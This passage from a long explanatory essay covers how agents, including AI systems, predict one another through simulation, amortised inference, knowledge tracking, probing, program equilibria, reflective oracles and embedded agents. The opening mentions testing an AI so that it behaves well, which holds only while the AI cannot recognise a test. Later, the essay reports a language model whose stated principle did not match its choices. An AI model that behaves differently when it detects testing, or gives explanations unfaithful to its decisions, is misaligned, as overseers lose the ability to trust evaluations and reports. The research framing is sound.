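The agent's best choice is p = 0 with no tests, p = 0.75 with one test and p = 1 with two. Two tests are therefore enough to make this agent behave well every time. This result holds only if the agent cannot recognise a test, which Kovařík and colleagues expect to become harder to ensure as AI agents grow more capable.

In *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* (2024), Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer go on to let the players observe simulations together, each unsure whether it is inside one. *Disentangling trust from cooperation* (2025) simulated the evolution of strategies in repeated games where monitoring the other player's actions reduces a player's payoff. Strategies of monitoring less once trust has built up evolved in a wide range of games. They increased cooperation most where the temptation to defect was large. Alice, who meets the AI only once, also has to check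 most often when that temptation is large.

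## What an agent can learn when it cannot simulate enough

Alice could buy an exact simulation of the company's AI for $7,000, but an agent with less computing power than the one it wants to predict may be unable to get one for any amount of money. Scott Aaronson points out in *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013) that an observer needs only slightly more computing power than another agent to predict it by computation. The time hierarchy theorem limits observers with less computing power, because it implies that no method that takes significantly fewer than n² steps can predict every program that runs for n² steps.

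The theorem is about the hardest cases, and many agents are easier to predict. For example, Monroe and colleagues' smallest Maia-3 network, with 5 million weights, predicted 55.4% of human chess moves. Their largest has 16 times as many weights and predicted only 1.7 percentage points more.

Limited computing time affects what an agent's model of others contains, as well as how accurate it is. A robot with a twentieth of a second to decide may have to rely on answers it computed overnight, or on a very simple record of what its colleague knows. It may wait for the colleague's behaviour to answer a question, or predict where the colleague will end up without working out how it gets there.

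### Doing the slow work in advance

An idle robot can simulate thousands of encounters overnight and train a network on the results. During the day, a quick pass through the network replaces much of the simulation. This is called *amortisation* because the robot does the slow calculation once and uses the results for all its later predictions.

*Neural Amortized Inference for Nested Multi-agent Reasoning* describes a version in which the network only makes suggestions and a planner checks them. In one test, a builder on a 20 × 20 grid wants to put two particular blocks together, out of ten. A second agent wants either to help or to hinder, but doesn't know which two blocks the builder wants. An observer has to work out from their moves whether the second agent is helping. There are 45 possible pairs of blocks and two possible intentions, so an exact calculation covers 90 hypotheses. The method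 works like this:

1. In advance, the program generates many episodes of a builder working alone and trains a network to guess the pair of blocks from the builder's moves.
2. In a new episode, the network proposes a few likely pairs.
3. For each proposal, a planner calculates how probable the second agent's moves would be if it were helping and if it were hindering.
4. The program gives each hypothesis a weight proportional to P(hypothesis) × P(moves | hypothesis) / q, where q is the probability that the network would propose it. Dividing by q stops a hypothesis from gaining weight just because the network proposes it often.

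With six hypotheses, this method was about as accurate as the exact calculation with 90. The network's guesses at the pair were right only about 17% of the time, compared with 2% for random guessing, so much of the accuracy must have come from the planner's check. A ToMnet trained to predict the answer directly from the moves did far worse.

In a second test, with three cars at an intersection, using nine hypotheses worked about as well as using 72. Drivers sometimes honked because they inferred that another driver hadn't seen them. The ToMnet predicted none of these honks.

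The method also beat the alternatives in tests with a fourth car or an inattentive driver, although it had trained on neither. The planner can evaluate new situations, but only for the hypotheses that the network proposes. Suppose the network draws six proposals, each with a 30% chance of being the true goal. All six miss it 0.7⁶, or 12%, of the time. If an unfamiliar layout cuts the chance per proposal to 2%, all six miss it 89% of the time. The program may at least be able to detect this failure, because none of its proposals will explain the moves well, and it can then run the full search. A network that produces the final answer by itself does so without this check.

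Chess engines use amortisation too. Monroe and colleagues trained a network to predict the moves of an engine that searched 600 positions per move. The network reached a rating of 2374 when it played its top prediction, and 2466 when it evaluated the position after each legal move, which takes about 20 times as much computation. As in the block game, a modest amount of checking improved on the network's first answer.

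Some later systems, such as those in *AutoToM* (2025) and *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (2025), replace the specially trained network with a general language model. A language model has been trained on far more kinds of situation than a network trained on one game. But it hasn't been trained on the slow simulation's results, so there is less reason to expect its suggestions to match them.

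### Tracking what another agent knows

An observer can also save computation by leaving detail out of its model. Suppose the colleague may be wrong about where five items are, and each could be in any of ten places. A full probability distribution over the arrangements has 100,000 entries. The planner in *Overcoming Multi-step Complexity in Multimodal Theory-of-Mind Reasoning* (2025) stores a separate distribution for each object, which here would take 50 numbers. Separate distributions can't represent a belief that two items are in the same place if the colleague is unsure which place it is.

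Quillien and Taylor-Davies (2026), in *Factive mindreading reflects the optimal use of limited cognitive resources*, consider a much simpler model. Storing someone else's complete picture of the world could take as much memory as storing one's own. The observer can instead keep one picture and tag each fact in it by whether the other agent knows it. They call this strategy *factive* because it can only tag facts. The observer can record that its colleague doesn't know where the parcel is, but not that the colleague wrongly thinks it is on shelf B.

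In Quillien and Taylor-Davies's task, someone puts an item in one of several boxes, and an actor may or may not see which. Sometimes the item then moves to a randomly chosen box without the actor seeing. The observer sees everything and has to predict which box the actor will open, but it can take in only a limited amount of information about what the actor saw and where the item started. The researchers calculated which use of this limited capacity would give the best predictions, rather than programming a strategy.

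In one of their settings there are three boxes, the actor sees the item placed 20% of the time, and the item then moves 5% of the time. The actor therefore knows where the item is in 0.2 × 0.95, or 19%, of cases. A tag recording whether the actor knows takes 0.70 bits on average, while a record of what it believes takes 1.04 bits. With ten boxes, the belief takes 1.39 bits because it has more possible locations, but the tag still takes 0.70. The tag leaves out something useful only when the actor saw the item placed and the item then moved, in 0.2 × 0.05, or 1%, of cases.

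The calculated strategies behaved as follows:

| What the actor has | Observer with no capacity | Low capacity | High capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Favours the right box, weakly | Favours the right box | Favours the right box strongly |
| No information | Wrongly favours the item's box | Correctly treats all boxes alike | Correctly treats all boxes alike |
| A false belief | Wrongly favours the item's box | Treats the boxes almost alike | Favours the box where the actor last saw the item |
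| A belief that is true by luck | Favours the right box, weakly | Treats the boxes almost alike | Favours the right box strongly |

The last row covers cases where the item leaves its box and then returns to it. The low-capacity observer does worse here than the one with no capacity. If the actor never slips, an observer that ignores everything about the actor should always give the item's box a probability of about 46%, the average over all cases. The low-capacity observer treats the actor as ignorant and gives each box about a third.

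Chimpanzees and rhesus macaques also fail to predict what someone with an accidentally true belief will do, even though they succeed when the person has knowledge. Young children fit the model less well, because they tend to predict that a person with a false belief will look where the item really is, whereas the low-capacity observer is almost undecided.

Tracking knowledge stopped being the best strategy when actors often had false beliefs. It also didn't emerge when the observer had to use some of its limited capacity to track the item. Tracking knowledge therefore saves capacity only if the observer already has an accurate picture of the world for its own purposes, as a warehouse robot usually would. When the item rarely moved, high-capacity observers often combined the two strategies, tracking knowledge by default and storing a belief only if the item had moved without the actor seeing.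 The main analysis leaves out the computation needed to turn the stored information into a prediction, and the observer always knows the actor's goal.

### Testing the real agent

The colleague is going to work out its own next move anyway, so the robot can sometimes wait and see what it does. It can also ask, or do something to provoke a revealing reaction. Each option takes time or effort, and the standard way to decide whether it is worthwhile is to calculate the *value of information*. *Calibrated Decision Models for Autonomous Penetration-Testing Harnesses* (2026), which applies the rule to programs that look for security flaws, gives it as

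VoI = E[max_a Q(b′, a)] − max_a Q(b, a)

Here b is the agent's current belief, b′ is its belief after the observation, and Q is the expected value of action a under a given belief. The agent should keep observing as long as the value of the next observation is greater than the value lost by making it.

The same rule can compare a probe with further simulation. Suppose the warehouse robot earns 10 points if it goes to a different shelf from its colleague, and nothing otherwise. It estimates a 60% chance that the colleague is heading for shelf A, so its best choice is B, which earns an expected 6 points. It could first run a short rollout that predicts the colleague's choice correctly 60% of the time, or a longer one that is right 70% of the time. It could also probe by edging towards B and watching the colleague's reaction, which would identify the colleague's goal correctly 90% of the time.

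| | Expected points | Value of information | Cost | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short rollout | 6 | 0 | 0.1 | −0.1 |
| Long rollout | 7 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Probe | 9 | 3 | 1 | 2 |

The robot should probe and then act, because the long rollout could not change its choice after any probe result. If the penalty for probing were more than 2.5 points, perhaps because the aisle was narrow, the long rollout would be better.

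The short rollout carries information but is worthless because it cannot improve the agent's choice. If it predicts A, the probability of A rises to 69%, and if it predicts B, the probability falls to 50%, but going to B is at least as good as going to A in both cases. *From Answers to Policies* (2026) makes the same distinction for AI systems that investigate faults, where a test may rule out some explanations without changing which repair is justified.

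A rollout also can't reveal what is on the colleague's order list, whereas the answer to a probe can depend on that list. But the example covers only the present decision, and a robot that considers only the present decision can fall into the exploration trap from the driving study.

*Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* (2026) compares two ways for a robot to choose actions that reveal a person's goal. The first picks the action expected to change the robot's beliefs about the goal the most. *Pride and Prejudice* (2026) similarly maximises information about another driver's preferences during lane changes. The second steers towards situations where people with different goals would act differently, whatever the robot currently believes. Suppose two goals call for different turns at a junction, and the robot is already 99% sure which goal the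 person has. The first method assigns little value to testing the person there, while the second still assigns it a high value. The extra test could waste time, but it could also expose a robot that is confidently wrong.

Choosing a good probe also takes computation. *Online Competitive Information Gathering for Partially Observable Trajectory Games* (2025) compared players that planned their movements to gather information with players that only used information they happened to receive. Planning to gather information lowered a player's costs in all but one case. In one pursuit game where the evader was also gathering information, it lowered the pursuer's average cost from 13.97 ± 1.92 to 12.98 ± 1.18, though these ranges overlap. This planning typically needed more iterations to reach a solution.

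Asking can be cheaper, if the answer is reliable. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, had 18 language models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, answer questions such as whether a patient had heart disease, and explain their answers. Five other models, mostly smaller than the strongest of the 18, then predicted what each would answer when one or two details changed. The researchers measured how much of the possible improvement the explanations delivered:

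gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If explanations raise accuracy from 80% to 86%, for example, the gain is 0.06 / 0.20, or 30%. Gains in the experiment ranged from 11% to 37%. A model's own explanation also helped more than one written by a different model that had given the same answer, even when the other model was stronger.

However, about 5–15% of the explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue towards four men instead of swerving into four women, and explained that it was following a principle of not intervening. When the men and women changed places, it chose to swerve.

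### Predicting the result without the moves

Suppose Garry Kasparov is playing a weaker grandmaster, Mr G. A poor chess player can only guess each player's next move by looking for the best one, and so makes the same guess for both. Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Belief in Intelligence* (2008) explains how the poor player can still believe that Kasparov is better: the poor player expects the game to end in one of the many positions where Kasparov has won.

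Chess ratings express this kind of belief as a number. A player rated 400 points above an opponent should score about 91% on average, counting a draw as half a win, and you can calculate this without understanding chess.

Yudkowsky's other example is a friend who drives you to the airport in a city you don't know. You can't predict any of the turns, but you can predict that you will arrive, and you would predict the same if your friend lived in another part of the city. To make this prediction, you need to know that your friend wants you to catch the flight, can plan a route and knows the city well enough.

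Simulating the moves can make the forecast worse. *Expected Creative Surprises*, a companion essay, describes a hypothetical computer that picks its moves at random according to a poor player's predictions of Kasparov. It would play much worse than Kasparov, because it would sometimes make a terrible move that the poor player considered unlikely but possible. If the predictions leave a 2% chance of a blunder on each move, 55% of simulated 40-move games will contain at least one. A poor player who used these games to forecast the winner would underestimate Kasparov's chances.

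Readers of the first essay objected that a pinball also takes an unpredictable path to a predictable end. One reply was that you can predict where the pinball will finish from the probability of each bounce, but you can't predict who wins from your probabilities for Kasparov's moves unless you also know that he is trying to win. Another reader compared Kasparov to a thermostat. You can predict a room's temperature without knowing when the heating will come on, because the thermostat switches it on and off to keep the room at a set temperature. I think the comparison is right, and it makes the argument less mysterious without weakening it. The observer only needs evidence that the agent reliably gets the result, such as Kasparov's record.

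Surprising moves alone don't show that an opponent is better than you. The companion essay says that the more a superior player's move surprises you, the more confident you should become that you will lose. But a reader pointed out that an opponent who moves at random will also surprise you, and then you should expect to win. *Unpredictability of AI* (2019) quotes the term "Vingean uncertainty", after the writer Vernor Vinge, for the case of the superior player, where the observer becomes less sure of the agent's exact actions and more sure of their final outcome.

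Researchers now make forecasts of this kind about language models. *What should an AI assessor optimise for?* (2025) defines an *assessor* as a system that predicts how well another system will score on a task without running that system or seeing its output. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) built assessors that needn't be able to do the tasks themselves. A language model rates each task on 18 scales, such as how much logical reasoning or scientific knowledge the task demands, and the assessor learns how these ratings relate to a particular model's successes and failures. In a simplified case with four scales, a model with abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 would probably fail a task with demands of 0, 4, 1 and 0, because the task demands 4 on the second scale and the model's ability there is only 2.

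In tests on 15 language models and 63 tasks, the approach predicted success on individual questions better than assessors based on numerical summaries of the question's text or on fine-tuned language models, especially on new tasks and benchmarks. You can't work out from an overall score, such as DeepSeek-R1's 79.8% on a well-known mathematics test, which questions the model will get wrong.

The evidence on small language models as assessors is mixed. *What should an AI assessor optimise for?* cites earlier work in which small models predicted larger models' performance on certain tasks, but in *PredictaBoard* (2025), small models fine-tuned as assessors couldn't compete with other kinds of assessor.

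### What remains out of reach

Amortisation requires running the slow calculation at least a few thousand times. In the warehouse example, four levels of nested prediction took 42 hours, so a thousand training examples would take nearly five years. A network trained on one level can make it faster to produce training data for the next, as in the driving test, but its errors then enter the data. The experiments stopped at the second level, where exact answers were still available for comparison, and there may be no practical way to check for errors at deeper levels.

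An observer with a coarse model can't recover what the model left out. If the item leaves its box without the actor seeing, an observer that tracks only knowledge marks the actor as ignorant. If the item then comes back, the observer's record contains nothing that would let it mark the actor as knowing again. The colleague whose old map shows the two shelves the wrong way round poses a similar problem. If the observer records only that the colleague doesn't know where shelf A is, it will consider both directions equally likely, although the colleague will reliably go the wrong way.

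An observer can't determine by watching and testing an agent what it will do in conditions that the observer never sees and can't create. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, give the example of a medical AI that chooses between two treatments and has learned exactly how well each one works for its present patients. Doctors then want to use it for patients who also take a drug that holds their blood pressure constant. Two models of the disease fit everything the AI has done and seen. According to one, the first treatment would help 20% of the new patients and the second 80%. According to the other, the figures are 80% and 40%. An observer can't tell from the AI's past behaviour which model it has learned, and so can't predict which treatment it will choose.

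Bellot and colleagues proved exactly when an observer can rule out at least one decision in cases like this. Ruling one out is more likely to be possible if the new condition was already common in the data. In the medical example, the observer can't rule out either treatment, even assuming that the AI is competent and always chooses what it expects to work best.

Forecasting only the result leaves out the steps, which the observer sometimes needs. A robot that is sure its colleague will reach shelf A still doesn't know which aisle to keep clear. The forecast also depends on knowing the agent's goal, and a mistake about the goal matters more when the agent is more capable. In the airport example, a friend who secretly wanted you to miss your flight would be more likely to succeed if they knew the city well.

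## Whether agents that predict each other can both be right

If two robots each run the other's program before they act, the first simulates the second, which simulates the first, and so on without end, so neither ever chooses a move. A faster computer could simulate more levels in the same time, but it would never finish.

Two programs can each contain the other's complete source code, even though this seems to require each to be longer than the other. A program can even contain its own complete source code, if it stores a text once and uses it twice, first as instructions and then as data. This English instruction works the same way: Print the following twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Print the following twice, the second time in quotation marks:". Anyone who follows it reproduces the whole instruction. Problems arise only when the programs run each other.

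Mutual prediction can also fail even when running time is unlimited. In *matching pennies*, two players each show heads or tails. The first wins if the coins match, and the second wins if they differ. If each player could predict the other's choice perfectly, the first would copy the second and the second would do the opposite of the first, but no pair of choices allows both. The players can both be right only about probabilities. If each shows heads half the time and expects the same of the other, both predictions are correct and neither player can gain by changing strategy.

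### Simulation that stops

Oesterheld (2019), in *Robust program equilibrium*, repaired the endless loop for programs that can read each other's source code. In a *program game*, each player submits a program, and the programs then read each other and choose the moves. Oesterheld's program for the prisoner's dilemma has two steps:

1. With probability ε, cooperate.
2. Otherwise, run the other player's program against this one, and do whatever it does.

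This is *grounded* simulation, because every chain of simulations eventually reaches a copy that stops at step 1. If two such programs meet and ε is 0.05, each copy has a 5% chance of stopping, so the expected length of the chain is 1/0.05 = 20 calls, counting the original program. Only about 0.6% of chains run past 100 calls. The last copy cooperates, the copy that called it does the same, and so on back to the start, so the two programs always cooperate.

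The same result follows from an equation. If c is the probability that each program cooperates, then

c = ε + (1 − ε)c

and the only solution is c = 1. Without step 1, ε is zero and the equation becomes c = c, which is true of any number. Two programs that simply copy each other could consistently both cooperate or both defect, and nothing in their code settles which.

Cooperation lasts only if neither player would gain by submitting a different program. In the prisoner's dilemma used earlier, cooperating costs a player 1 point and gives the other 2. Suppose that one player submits a program that cooperates with probability q when it meets the grounded program. The grounded program then cooperates with probability ε + (1 − ε)q, so the other player expects

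2 × (ε + (1 − ε)q) − q = 2ε + (1 − 2ε)q

If ε is below 0.5, this rises with q, so full cooperation is best. At ε = 0.05, always cooperating earns 1 point and always defecting earns 0.1. More generally, if cooperating takes k points from one player and gives the other b, ε must be less than 1 − k/b. If cooperating took 1 point and gave only 1.04, an ε of 0.05 would be too large, because the free cooperation at step 1 would be worth more than the small gain from returning it.

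The calculation assumes that a program acts the same way in a simulation as in the real game. It also treats the 20 calls as free, whereas Alice had to pay to simulate the company's AI.

Oesterheld compares the program to tit-for-tat. The chain of simulations works like an imaginary repeated game, in which each call is a round and ε is the chance that a given round is the first. Oesterheld uses this similarity to turn other strategies for repeated games into programs for games played once, and proves that the programs inherit properties of the strategies.

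### Copies and proofs

In an older solution, from Moshe Tennenholtz in 2004, a program simulates nothing and cooperates only if the opponent's code is identical to its own. But as Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) point out in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, people in different communities might write slightly different versions of the program, which would then defect against each other. Grounded simulation depends only on what the other program does, so renaming a variable makes no difference.

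A third kind of program searches for proofs. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) analyses one called FairBot, which looks for a proof, up to a certain length, that its opponent will cooperate. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. Two FairBots cooperate with each other if the length limit is high enough, even though each cooperates only after finding a proof that the other will.

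The reason is a version of Löb's theorem. In the original theorem, a formal system that can prove "if X is provable, then X is true" can also prove X. Let X be "both FairBots cooperate". If a proof of X exists, both programs will find it and cooperate, which makes X true. The system can prove this from their code, so by the theorem it can prove X. The version for FairBot also accounts for the lengths of the proofs. But Cooper and colleagues note that if the opponent is a large neural network, it may be impossible to prove anything useful about what it will do, although running the network is much easier.

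One weakness of grounded simulation is that it cooperates with a program that always cooperates, earning 1 point when it could have defected and earned 2. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) includes a more prudent, proof-based program that cooperates only if it can prove that its opponent would probably defect against a program that always defects. It doesn't require proof of certain defection because a grounded program sometimes cooperates even with a defector.

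### Three or more players

With three players, each program has two others to simulate. If it runs each of them with probability 0.95, every call produces an average of 1.9 new calls, and the average number of calls per level grows to about 613 by the tenth level. The simulation may never finish. Simulating only one player, chosen at random, would keep the chain short, but in some games the program would punish the wrong player. It might detect player 2's defection but not the defection by player 3 that prompted it.

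Cooper and colleagues solved this by giving all the programs the same list of random numbers. Suppose that ε is 0.05 and the list begins 0.62, 0.31, 0.88, 0.02. Three numbers come before the first one below 0.05, so each program acts as if three rounds had already been played. It reconstructs those rounds by running all the programs with one, two or three numbers removed from the front of the list. Those copies have fewer earlier rounds to simulate, and a copy with none chooses its move immediately. Each program therefore has the whole simulated history, including who defected first.

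Simulation-based programs that share a list of random numbers can sustain any achievable set of payoffs in which each player does better than the worst the others could force on it. Cooper and colleagues proved that without shared randomness, these programs can't sustain some of the outcomes that Tennenholtz's copy-checking programs can.

### Learning without reading the code

Most agents can't read each other's programs, so they have to learn from what the others do. Kalai and Lehrer (1993), in *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium*, gave the main positive result. In their model, the players repeat the same game. Each knows its own payoffs, starts with beliefs about the others' strategies, updates them by Bayes' rule, and always plays a best reply to its current beliefs. These beliefs contain a *grain of truth* if each player initially gives some positive probability, however small,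 to the strategies the others are actually using. In that case, the players eventually predict one another's moves accurately, and their play approaches a Nash equilibrium.

A tiny grain of truth is enough because it limits how often a player can be badly surprised. Suppose a player gives a probability of 1 in 1,000 to its opponent's true strategy, which involves no randomness. The player then gives at least 1 in 1,000 to the exact sequence of moves that will follow, however long the game lasts. Each time it gives the actual next move a probability of 50%, its probability for the sequence so far halves, and ten halvings would bring it down to 1 in 1,024. This can therefore happen at most nine times, even in an infinite game.

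A player can give positive probability to everything its opponent might do in the next hundred rounds and still fail to learn to predict the opponent. If the player believes that its opponent tosses a fair coin, it gives every finite sequence of moves a positive probability but gives "heads forever" zero probability, and it will still forecast heads at 50% after a million heads in a row. Sandroni and Werlang (1995) note in *A comment on 'Rational learning lead to nash equilibrium'* that the condition is fairly mild in games that end, but much stronger in infinite games, where it also covers events that nobody can observe in finite time.

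### Why the grain of truth is hard to get

Suppose each player in matching pennies believes the other is tossing a coin with some unknown bias. The best reply is to count the other's past moves and choose a side accordingly. But a player who does this is not tossing a coin, so both players are wrong about each other. They could add counting strategies to the possibilities they consider, but the best reply would then include ways of outguessing a counter, which are not on the new list either. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, describe this as a circular dependency. Changing what one agent considers possible changes its best policy, and the other agent may not have considered that new policy.

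John Nachbar showed that the difficulty is general. According to a loose summary in *Fixed points in mortal population games*, if a set of strategies is rich enough, the players can't all predict their opponents' strategies and also use strategies from the set themselves.

In matching pennies, the first player tries to match the second player's choice, and the second player tries to avoid a match. Suppose that the first player's strategy chooses heads or tails without randomizing. The second player could use a strategy that works out what the first player will do next and does the opposite, which is only slightly more complicated. A rich set of strategies that contains the first player's would normally contain this one too. If the first player could learn to predict every strategy in the set, it would learn to predict this one and start matching it, which is impossible because this strategy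 always does the opposite. The first player must therefore either fail to predict some strategies in the set or use a strategy outside it.

*Fixed points in mortal population games* also cites a theorem by Foster and Young that in almost all two-player games with uncertain payoffs, rational players fail to learn each other's strategies and do not reach a Nash equilibrium.

Players can avoid the problem by being slightly less rational. In *Almost-Rational Learning of Nash Equilibrium without Absolute Continuity*, Bayesian learners start without a grain of truth, but have a very small chance of revising their beliefs when they predict badly. Their play still converges to a Nash equilibrium. A strict Bayesian can't revise its beliefs this way, because evidence can't raise a probability that starts at zero.

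### Reflective oracles

Satisfying Kalai and Lehrer's condition in general requires a set of hypotheses that includes the agents who reason with it. The set of ordinary computer programs fails this requirement for AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideally intelligent agent. AIXI considers every environment that a program could generate, gives simpler ones more weight, and plans perfectly. No program can carry out AIXI's calculations, so AIXI never considers a world that contains a second AIXI.

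Fallenstein and colleagues proposed a solution in 2015 that uses a *reflective oracle*. In computer science, an *oracle* is an imaginary device that answers questions no program can answer. A reflective oracle answers questions of the form "Is the probability that this machine outputs 1 greater than p?", where the machine can consult the same oracle.

Suppose a machine asks an oracle whether its own probability of outputting 1 is greater than a half, then does the opposite of what the answer implies. It outputs 0 if the oracle answers yes and 1 if the oracle answers no, so either fixed answer is wrong. A reflective oracle avoids this paradox because it may answer at random when the probability exactly equals the threshold in the question. If it answers yes half the time, the machine outputs 1 half the time, and the oracle has made no mistake. Randomness solves the same problem in matching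 pennies. Fallenstein and colleagues proved that such an oracle exists as a mathematical object.

In *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016) considered all the environments that machines with a reflective oracle can generate. They proved that such a machine can also carry out the best policy for an agent that is uncertain which of these environments it is in. The set therefore includes environments that contain other agents of the same kind, so each agent has a grain of truth about the others. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) extends the construction and uses it to build an agent with consistent beliefs about its own policy.

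No ordinary program can answer every question that a reflective oracle can, but some reflective oracles are *limit computable*, which means that a program can produce a series of guesses that approach the right answer. A simpler example is the question of whether a program will ever stop. One can run the program, guess "no" while it keeps going, and switch to "yes" if it stops. The guess changes at most once and is right in the end, but if the answer is "no", this method never confirms it.

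| | What a program can do |
|---|---|
| Some reflective oracles | Approach the answers in the limit |
| AIXI | Not even that |
| An agent within a fixed margin of AIXI's performance | Approach its choices in the limit |
| The best policy over environments that use a reflective oracle | Compute it, if someone supplies the oracle |

A robot in an aisle can't use predictions that become accurate only eventually. The solution shows that equally powerful agents can predict each other without contradiction, but it doesn't provide a method for doing so.

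### Agents that predict themselves

AIXI treats its own policy as something outside the world it is learning about. Meulemans and colleagues study *embedded* agents, which treat themselves as part of that world. Each hypothesis is a whole "universe", a rule that generates the agent's own actions as well as everything it observes. After choosing an action a, the agent updates its probability for each universe λ as it would after any other piece of evidence:

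P(λ | history, a) ∝ P(λ | history) × P(a | λ, history)

The agent can therefore learn something about other agents from its own choice. Suppose that a robot knows its colleague might be running the same software, but not how that software behaves when two robots meet. If it finds itself giving way, it assigns more probability to universes in which the software gives way, and so to its colleague giving way too. The robots' choices are linked because they have a common origin, although neither robot influences the other. Meulemans and colleagues also mention agents that arrive separately at the same solution to a task.

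The extreme case is the *twin prisoner's dilemma*, in which an agent plays one round against an exact copy of itself. Both must make the same move, so an embedded agent cooperates, since it can expect 1 point if it cooperates and 0 if it defects.

An agent can have reason to cooperate without being certain that it faces a copy of itself. Suppose the other agent is a copy with probability α and otherwise cooperates half the time. If α = 0.7, the other agent cooperates with probability 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.85 when the first agent cooperates, and 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15 when the first agent defects. The first agent therefore earns an average of 2 × 0.85 − 1 = 0.7 points by cooperating and 2 × 0.15 = 0.3 by defecting. With these payoffs, cooperation is better whenever α is above 0.5.

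Two copies can also discover that they are copies. Meulemans and colleagues analyse a repeated version in which each agent cares only about the current round. Each starts with a probability α that the other is a copy, and otherwise treats the other's policy as a separate draw from the same pool. Let m be the share of the pool that would have defected in every round so far. If the agents are copies, one draw from the pool has to explain the whole record, which has probability m. If they are not, two separate draws have to, which has probability m². The odds that they are copies are therefore

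α × m : (1 − α) × m², or α : (1 − α)m

Suppose that α is 0.25, that a fifth of the pool always defects, and that half of the remaining policies drop out with each round of defection. After one, two and three rounds, m is 0.6, 0.4 and 0.3, and the probability of a copy is 36%, 45% and 53%. Both agents defect for three rounds and cooperate from the fourth. If α were 0.1, the probability would never rise above 36%, and they would defect forever. Whether the agents cooperate therefore depends on their prior beliefs.

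Meulemans and colleagues argue that a high α is reasonable, because a universe with two copies of one agent has a description about half as long as a universe with two different agents of similar complexity. They also prove that a prior that favours short descriptions, as AIXI's does, always links an agent's policy to its environment to some extent. But the theorem doesn't give the strength of the link in a particular case, and in this example the difference between 10% and 25% determines the outcome.

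### What the embedded agents converge to

Standard equilibrium concepts assume that the other players' policies stay the same when one player changes its move, so Meulemans and colleagues define new ones. In a *subjective embedded equilibrium*, each agent does what is best given its beliefs, including those about how similar the others are to it, and nothing that happens contradicts those beliefs. In an *embedded equilibrium*, the agents also agree on what it would indicate about the others if one of them changed its move. Mutual cooperation between twins can be both kinds of equilibrium, although it is not a Nash equilibrium.

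The paper proves that embedded agents playing a repeated game come arbitrarily close to a subjective embedded equilibrium if they have a grain of truth and never rule out any action completely. If they also share the same prior, their play approaches an embedded equilibrium. To supply the grain of truth, the paper adapts reflective oracles and introduces a second kind of oracle, which answers questions about the agents' shared predictive model. This second oracle requires all the agents to have the same prior, and the agents can plan only a limited number of steps ahead, though that number may grow over time.

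A further theorem gives a much weaker guarantee for settings in which agents see only part of what happens and have to learn what their rewards are. For *any* set of policies without randomness, however bad, there are beliefs that make it a subjective equilibrium. Agents can correctly predict everything that happens under these policies and still be wrong about the actions they avoid. For example, a robot might never leave its usual aisle because it is convinced that leaving would be a disaster, and so never find out whether that is true. This is the exploration trap from the driving study. Embedded agents can also fall into it by treating the act of leaving the aisle as evidence that they live in a bad universe.

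### The causal objection

According to *causal decision theory*, an agent should choose the action with the best effects. Here that action is defecting, which earns 1 point more whatever the twin does. Cooperating may be good news about the twin's move, but a causal decision theorist would say that it does not affect that move. Embedded agents follow *evidential decision theory*, according to which an agent should choose the action that would be the best news.

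Meulemans and colleagues reply that causal reasoning suits an agent that acts on a system from outside. An embedded agent's deliberation is part of the universe it is predicting. If it treats its choice as an outside intervention, it ignores what the choice reveals about similar agents, so it predicts less accurately and gets less reward. When an agent plays an exact copy of itself, one player can't defect while the other cooperates.

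This reply is strong as an argument about prediction, but the disagreement is over what a choice should be compared with, and better forecasts don't settle that. A causal decision theorist can agree that the twins will make the same move and still insist that each would have earned more by defecting, given what the other did. They can also agree that it would be better to *build* robots that cooperate with their copies, since the design affects what both robots do. Meulemans and colleagues also give two practical reasons for the evidential approach. It makes new forms of cooperation possible, and it fits current predictive models, which estimate what tends to follow an action and don't easily separate causes from correlations.

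An agent's behaviour may not reveal which kind of reasoning it uses. In another example, an agent that isn't embedded learns to cooperate with its twin because it comes to believe that the environment copies its moves. That belief is false, but nothing the agent sees contradicts it.

### How much of this applies to real systems

Grounded simulation is the easiest of these ideas to use, because it requires only a few lines of code and works on programs that nobody can interpret. Cooper and colleagues suggest that program games could describe smart contracts, or language models that act on prompts written by people. But each program must be able to run the other with the inputs the other will really have, and there must be a guarantee that the code it runs is the code that will act. With an ε of 0.05, the simulation also takes 20 calls on average, which could last minutes if each call runs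 a large model.

The results about learning are further from practice. Meulemans and colleagues acknowledge that no computer can run their agents, and that any practical approximation will probably lack a grain of truth. Nobody knows whether the benefits would then shrink gradually or disappear. Their agents also agree partly because they all consult the same oracle, whose answers are consistent from the start, whereas two robots from different suppliers have no such shared oracle.

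The closest real counterpart to the agents in the theorems is a neural network that predicts an agent's own actions along with its observations, as in Predictive Policy Improvement. A network trained on records of agents that predict one another can give an answer in one pass, so it avoids the loop of agents simulating each other, but its answer can still be wrong. The theorems assume exact Bayesian updating over the agent's whole life, whereas the network is trained on batches of past episodes, and how to train a network to approximate that updating is an open problem.

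Similar agents are more common in practice than the twin prisoner's dilemma may suggest, since companies can run many copies of one model. But identical software doesn't guarantee identical choices, as the example of the robot with the old map showed, so the twin argument doesn't apply to copies with different instructions or histories.

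## When an explicit model of the other agent improves decisions

A forecast is useless if it cannot change the robot's choice, as with the short rollout in the warehouse example. Suppose the robot can take the main aisle, which takes 10 seconds if it is clear and 14 if the colleague is in it, or go round the side, which always takes 20. Even a perfect forecast would save no time, because the main aisle is faster either way.

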